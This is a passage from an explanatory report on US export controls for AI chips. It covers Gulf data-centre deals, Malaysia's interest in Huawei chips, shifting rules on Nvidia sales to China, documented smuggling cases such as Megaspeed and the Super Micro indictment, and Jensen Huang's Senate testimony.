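During Trump's tour of the Gulf that week, companies announced AI projects worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The largest was a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi led by G42, with OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia taking part. Hawkins put its planned capacity at five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Saudi Arabia was also to receive large numbers of Nvidia and AMD chips. Despite these announcements, each chip export still needed a licence.

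The Commerce Department took another six months to license sales to the two countries' leading AI companies. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported that the department approved sales to G42 and its Saudi rival, Humain, in November 2025. Each could buy computing power equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors if it met security and reporting requirements. For G42, that was about a third of its annual share under the terms reported in May.

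The number of those chips that have arrived is unconfirmed. BIS was still vetting Nvidia exports to the Middle East in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government. So the approvals are the strongest evidence of what the Gulf companies obtained, and they cover far fewer chips than the May headlines suggested.

### Market share and leakage

The deals divided Trump's officials as well as Congress. Hawkins told the podcast that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, believed the United States would win the AI race if its companies sold the great majority of the world's AI hardware. Sacks had spent several days in the UAE before Trump's visit, and wrote afterwards that American companies were "no longer the only game in town". He thought that if Washington refused to sell to countries such as the UAE, they would eventually buy from Huawei and build their AI industries on Chinese technology.

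Hawkins grouped the objections into two kinds, one of which was economic. Critics, especially Democrats, asked why American companies should build a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi when they could build it in Ohio or Pennsylvania. Supporters answered that Trump was also making it easier to build at home, and that the UAE had agreed to match American investment in the Gulf with investment in the United States. The diffusion rule had addressed this worry more directly by setting the share of computing power that companies had to keep at home and in allied countries. Hawkins expected the United States to keep the vast majority of the world's computing power even if all the Gulf projects went ahead.

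The other objection was that China might benefit, and Hawkins described three ways this could happen. Someone could divert the chips to China, Chinese companies could train their models on them remotely, or a Gulf country could learn from American technology and then invest in Chinese companies.

Diversion, remote access, and the transfer of money and know-how each need a different safeguard. An inspector can find diversion by counting the chips in a data centre, although the United States has very few inspectors abroad. Counting doesn't help against remote access, because the chips never move, so the operator has to check who its customers are and what they are running. Preventing the transfer of money and know-how requires conditions on the buyer's other business. G42, for example, promised under Biden to divest from Huawei, though some Pentagon officials doubted it would fully keep that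 promise.

Hawkins said the UAE agreement had general provisions on all three, but companies announced their projects before officials settled the details. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called for "verifiable guardrails" before any more agreements.

Market share is a poor measure of these risks. If G42 bought an Nvidia chip and rented it to a Chinese AI company, Sacks could still count the sale as an American win. The administration did not place broad limits on such rentals until November 2026. Within weeks, China's largest technology companies were moving money to domestic chips, according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026).

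Sacks's argument also depends on when Huawei can export chips in large numbers. In January 2025, Hawkins and Leonard had written that countries were willing to "jump through hoops" for American chips because Chinese ones were so much weaker. As long as that is true, Washington can demand strict conditions without losing customers. Sacks thought this advantage would not last, but in mid-2025 Chinese factories could meet only a fraction of demand at home, so Washington could still have asked the Gulf states for more.

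### Malaysia's Huawei chips

In May 2025, Teo Nie Ching announced 3,000 Huawei chips for Malaysia, but the announcement was retracted. Some people in Washington agreed with Sacks that it showed Chinese competition had arrived. Others saw it as propaganda from Huawei, which could not yet supply its own country.

The system in Malaysia was tiny. Its first stage ran on eight Huawei chips, Teo said, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*. Huawei told reporters that it had sold none of its Ascend AI chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none, Taipei Times reported. Malaysia's trade ministry then described the system as a private project of a local company, Skyvast, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025). But the country's Digital Ministry had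 earlier announced the agreement between Skyvast and Huawei and specifically mentioned Ascend chips, Developing Telecoms found.

Days before Teo's speech, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could violate American export controls. The department later dropped those words during a dispute with Beijing. Malaysia gave no reason for its retraction, but Hawkins considered the warning important for understanding it, and some Trump officials took the retraction as proof that the warning had worked.

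After the retraction, Sacks conceded that 3,000 chips was not a lot but said the plan showed that China intended to export. He was right about China's intention, but the episode did little to support his case for selling American chips quickly, since Malaysia backed down before Huawei had delivered anywhere near 3,000 chips, possibly because of an American threat.

In September 2026, Hawkins, Faris Mokhtar and Niki Koswanage reported for Bloomberg that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei for a national AI programme worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million), according to TNW's *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports*. The programme would use the Ascend 910C, one of the chips the Commerce Department had warned about. The report relied on anonymous sources, and Malaysia had not signed anything.

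This time the plan was a government programme, and a much more serious test of Sacks's argument. Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) said choosing Huawei would be a major victory for Chinese AI technology. Yet Malaysia already had plenty of American chips in its data centres, so a shortage does not explain its interest in Huawei. The programme's purpose was to keep government data, including military and intelligence material, under Malaysian control. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had complained about the Cloud Act, which lets US courts order American technology companies to hand over data they hold abroad.

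That law is a good reason to avoid an American cloud company but a weaker reason to avoid American chips, because Nvidia does not hold the data its customers process. Malaysia chose Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked operator, through a public tender. The company already ran an AI service on Nvidia chips, but it was also a Huawei partner and used Huawei technology in its cloud. Anwar's government was discussing a second tender in which Nvidia could compete more directly. The final choice is unconfirmed.

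### The draft rule of March 2026

The Trump administration never settled on a general replacement for the diffusion rule. By July 2025 officials were debating whether to drop the idea, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025). On 26 February 2026, a government website listed a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" as under review by other agencies, Freifeld reported for Reuters.

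The draft that Bloomberg Government described in March went further than the diffusion rule, because even the 18 allies would have needed American permission for almost every purchase. According to Eastland (2026), in *US withdraws draft rule calling for global AI chip permits*, BIS would have reviewed applications case by case, considering how much computing power a buyer wanted and whether its government had an agreement with Washington. The plan would also have given BIS much more work when it was already struggling with its existing applications.

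The Commerce Department responded to the report by promising not to return to Biden's framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous". It withdrew the draft on 13 March, and an unnamed US official told Reuters that the rule "was always a draft". Three days after the withdrawal, the department invited groups of American companies to propose packages of AI technology for export, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

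The available evidence does not show that Hawkins broke this news. Maggie Eastland wrote Bloomberg's story on the withdrawal, and the byline on the original report is unconfirmed.

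## Nvidia's sales to China and the smuggling of its chips

While US officials argued over rules for the rest of the world, they kept changing their minds about how much Nvidia could sell to China. Nvidia's chips were also reaching China without permission. That trade is much harder to measure than the legal one, because the people who know its size have good reason to hide it.

### Sales with permission

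In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese regulators were discouraging local companies from buying the H20, the weakened accelerator Nvidia made for China. The guidance, which was not a ban, favoured Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. On 15 April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that Washington now required a licence for the H20, and said it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the company said US officials had assured it that they would grant licences. By then Beijing was the bigger obstacle, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

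That November, Bloomberg reported that US officials were discussing sales of the much stronger H200. President Trump approved the idea in December, and in January 2026 BIS opened its case-by-case licensing route. One condition limited the computing power an exporter could ship to China to half of what it sold to American customers. David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee on 24 February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The number sold since then is unconfirmed.

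Supporters of the sales argue that the revenue helps Nvidia pay for research and that Chinese developers who build on its chips and software stay dependent on an American supplier. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in Senate testimony in December 2026 that America must win the global AI race, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Opponents reply that every chip adds to a rival's computing power. The H200 has nearly seven times the computing power of the H20, and Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* found it hard to see how selling it could help hinder China. Chinese companies will also become dependent only if Beijing lets them, and its treatment of the H20 suggests it won't.

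Congress has considered bills that would take some of these decisions away from the administration. Hawkins's byline on Bloomberg's coverage of the chip export bills is unconfirmed. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are, and the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales. Both had bipartisan support in early December 2026 but had not become law, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A third bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, but Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache* reported that export controls were also under discussion for the next defence bill, and that White House officials sent congressional staff their comments in late October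 2026.

### The Singapore servers

In March 2025, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) reported on an inquiry into servers made by two American companies, Dell and Super Micro. Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said publicly that the suspects had misled the suppliers about who would use the servers, which then went from Singapore to Malaysia.

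Shanmugam said the servers "may contain Nvidia chips" and that investigators did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. He had asked Malaysia and the United States for help in finding out. He did not link the case to any Chinese buyer, although US officials were separately investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through Singapore. Singapore was investigating suspected fraud, not enforcing American export controls. Its police had acted on an anonymous tip, and prosecutors had charged three men with fraud a few days earlier. Prosecutors could prove the charge by showing that the men lied to the suppliers, even if nobody ever found the servers in China. The outcome of the case is unconfirmed.

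The story also reported that Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers in Singapore, and that a senior Singaporean official said chips shipped to the country accounted for less than 1% of the company's revenue. International companies often pay from an office in one country for goods they want delivered to another, so billing records are a poor guide to where chips are. The gap between the two figures does not show that chips billed to Singapore but shipped elsewhere went to China.

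The United States then put pressure on Malaysia, which was also on the route. Later that month, the country's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said Washington had asked it to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). He said Washington wanted to make sure that servers went where they were supposed to go and did not "suddenly move to another ship".

### Plans for 115,000 chips in the desert

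In July 2025 Hawkins and three Bloomberg colleagues, Andy Lin, Colum Murphy and James Mayger, looked for projects in China that would need barred chips, rather than following shipments out of South-East Asia. They used investment approvals, tender documents and company filings, according to TipRanks. They found plans for 39 data centres, mostly in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai, with more than 115,000 of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between them, as 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reported. The United States barred both models from China at the time. Most of the chips were to go into a single compound in Xinjiang. Invezz (2025) placed the building boom in Yiwu county, on the edge of the Gobi Desert.

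The location makes commercial sense because data centres need a great deal of electricity and Xinjiang has plenty of solar, wind and coal power. If the operators could fill the compound, they could use it to train large language models like DeepSeek's, although it would still be tiny by American standards.

None of these documents shows that a chip arrived. Even a tender shows only that a buyer was asking for offers, and its specifications may name a chip that no bidder can supply. To prove that the companies had the chips, the reporters would have needed later evidence, such as a delivery record, a serial number, or a look inside the building. The Asia Business Daily reported Bloomberg's statement that it had found no evidence that the companies had acquired the chips, but titled the article *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*.

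Developers may also have reason to overstate their plans, because a project that promises the best chips is likely to look more attractive to a local government offering land and cheap power. But companies that name barred American chips in official documents evidently do not expect trouble from Chinese authorities, and some must have thought they could get the chips.

US officials who spoke to Bloomberg doubted that the data centres in western China could obtain 115,000 barred Nvidia chips. They estimated that the whole country had about 25,000, less than a quarter of that number. RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reported a similar argument from Nvidia, that smuggled products could not support an efficient data centre at scale. Nvidia had an interest in playing down smuggling, but large clusters do need repairs and technical support, which it does not provide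 for smuggled chips.

The officials' figure is an estimate, and others are far higher. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* cites experts who say smuggling networks may have moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China. The estimates differ too much to show, on their own, whether the desert projects were realistic.

Trade and procurement records give much smaller numbers but better evidence. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in the seven months to January 2026, which sellers had bundled into much larger contracts. That is about $30,000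 a chip, and at that price the 50 shipments would contain roughly 450 chips, less than 0.5% of the number sought for the desert projects. These are minimum figures, because competent smugglers would leave no such records.

### Malaysia, Thailand and Chinese subsidiaries

The same month, Bloomberg reported on the draft rule that would have required licences for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand, with temporary exemptions for companies from the United States and friendly countries. Officials wanted to stop chips from being diverted through the two countries. The draft would also have formally repealed the AI diffusion rule. BIS did not publish it in 2025. Malaysia began requiring its own permit for exports of American AI chips that July. The US licence requirement came sixteen months after the report, in a broader rule that also covered three other countries.

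Bloomberg also reported in 2025 that the administration planned to restrict subsidiaries of Chinese companies on the Entity List. BIS published the rule that September, extending the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. After about six weeks, BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 under the trade truce with Beijing. It is unconfirmed whether the rule has applied again since that year ended. The rule would not have covered every Chinese buyer, because many large Chinese technology companies are not on the list.

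### Megaspeed

The best-known smuggling case involves Megaspeed, a young Singaporean "neocloud" that buys AI chips in bulk and rents out their computing power. The New York Times investigated the company in October 2025, and Bloomberg followed in December with a detailed comparison of its imports and its data centres. Hawkins's byline on the Bloomberg investigation is unconfirmed. Ben's Bites' *Bain's data center unit cuts ties with Megaspeed* credits Kari Soo Lindberg with a follow-up in April 2026.

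Megaspeed split off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, in 2023. That November it passed to a Singaporean shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, now Megaspeed's chief executive, and four days later Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware without explaining where the money came from.

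The import figures, which Bloomberg took from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, showed about 136,000 chips. More than half, or at least 68,000, were from Nvidia's Blackwell line, which is newer than the H200 and barred from China. But Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) reported that Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited Megaspeed's data centres, according to inventory details that Nvidia had shared with US officials.

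Nvidia responded that many of the chips were in storage. A company official said Nvidia had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the stored chips accounted for the difference. In mid-November Nvidia had said that the chips were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said only that it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again. Megaspeed said it was a Singaporean company that complied with all applicable laws, including US export controls. Nvidia said Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders.

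Megaspeed's warehouses may have been full for an innocent reason. The company made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the diffusion rule would have made it harder to buy chips in South-East Asia, and a company rushing to beat that deadline might well buy more than it could install. Still, most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg's report, which is a long time to leave such expensive equipment uninstalled.

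Other evidence pointed to China but was inconclusive. An investor presentation in Mandarin described a large computing cluster in an unnamed "specific area". A Chinese company with the same branding was advertising for people to work on restricted Nvidia chips near a site in Shanghai. Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers. The strongest finding was the mismatch in the count, which only a full inventory could explain.

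Megaspeed's known business with China was legal at the time. It rented chips in South-East Asia to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, and US rules allowed Chinese companies to rent chips outside China. But Megaspeed lost business because of the investigation. By February 2026 Bridge Data Centres, owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, had given all 68.4 megawatts it had set aside for Megaspeed to another company, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026).

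### Charges and convictions

Megaspeed was under investigation, but prosecutors had already brought charges in other cases. In October 2025, the owner of a Texas company pleaded guilty to smuggling in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Authorities intercepted some of the chips. His plea is stronger proof of smuggling than any of the investigations based on trade or planning records. In November, US authorities arrested four people accused of sending hundreds of Nvidia chips to China, according to *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025).

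In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in South-East Asia. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and the case did not name Super Micro or any of its other executives, according to Fortune (2026). The alleged scheme was worth almost 200 times as much as the diverted shipments that C4ADS found.

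The indictment called the intermediary only "Company-1". In May 2026, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it was a Bangkok firm with a leading role in Thailand's national AI programme, and that Alibaba was one of several end customers (*US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand*, 2026). A court will test the public charges against Liaw, but the claim about Alibaba remains an allegation from anonymous sources.

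### The gap for overseas subsidiaries

Some Chinese companies may not have needed to smuggle Nvidia's chips. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June 2026 that officials worried companies such as Alibaba had legally bought servers with Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. These companies might also have been able to have their own AI chips made at TSMC.

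The problem arose when the administration abandoned the diffusion rule, which had reinforced earlier guidance that a company headquartered in China needed a licence wherever it took delivery. BIS left unclear which of these provisions still applied. On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance that exporters needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent was in China, wherever that company was located. Trump officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

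If the licence requirement had lapsed, a year of sales to the subsidiaries was legal, even if officials disliked them. If it had remained in force, the sellers broke the law by not applying for licences. Neither case involves smuggling in the ordinary sense, since a subsidiary could openly buy the chips and run them in Malaysia.

### The data-centre rule of November 2026

Even with the guidance in place, a Chinese company could rent chips instead of smuggling them. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was planning to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, worth around $2.5 billion, in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). That is more than 600 times as many chips as C4ADS found in the universities' purchases.

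The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this business. Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H100s would reach that limit. ByteDance's project would be more than 47 times the limit even if each B200 counted as only one H100. BIS counts data centres that share resources as a single system, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between buildings.

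The rule also applies when a data centre changes customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster called BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "significant but contestable". The claims could matter to companies like Megaspeed, and Nvidia had described Megaspeed's business with Alibaba as permitted.

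To curb diversion, BIS added licence requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempted qualifying American companies that report their shipments. The July 2025 draft had covered only Malaysia and Thailand. The rule also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, a year and a half after BIS stopped enforcing it.

BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS normally writes export controls, so this was an odd thing for it to point out. The announcement came as questions were growing about how the Commerce Department had allowed the loopholes, PBS News noted.

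### Huang's testimony

In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

Huang conceded more about smuggling than Nvidia had before. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026) in *Jensen Huang hearing*. He blamed a supply chain in which Nvidia's chips pass through several companies before reaching a data centre, and insisted that Nvidia had followed the law and never knowingly diverted anything. His statement confirms that smuggling happens, which the Texas guilty plea had already established, but does not indicate how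 much.

Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, though Nvidia and the Justice Department were still investigating. But he also said Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect its shipments. "They didn't want us to look at all the boxes," he said, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put the company on a no-sale list. This weakens Nvidia's earlier assurances, because Nvidia could not be sure what was in the boxes it hadn't opened, although Huang did not make clear whether the refusals came before or after its statements in 2025. Teter had testified the day before, and The Korea Times described the two men's accounts as contradictory.

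Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said the main questions were how Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.
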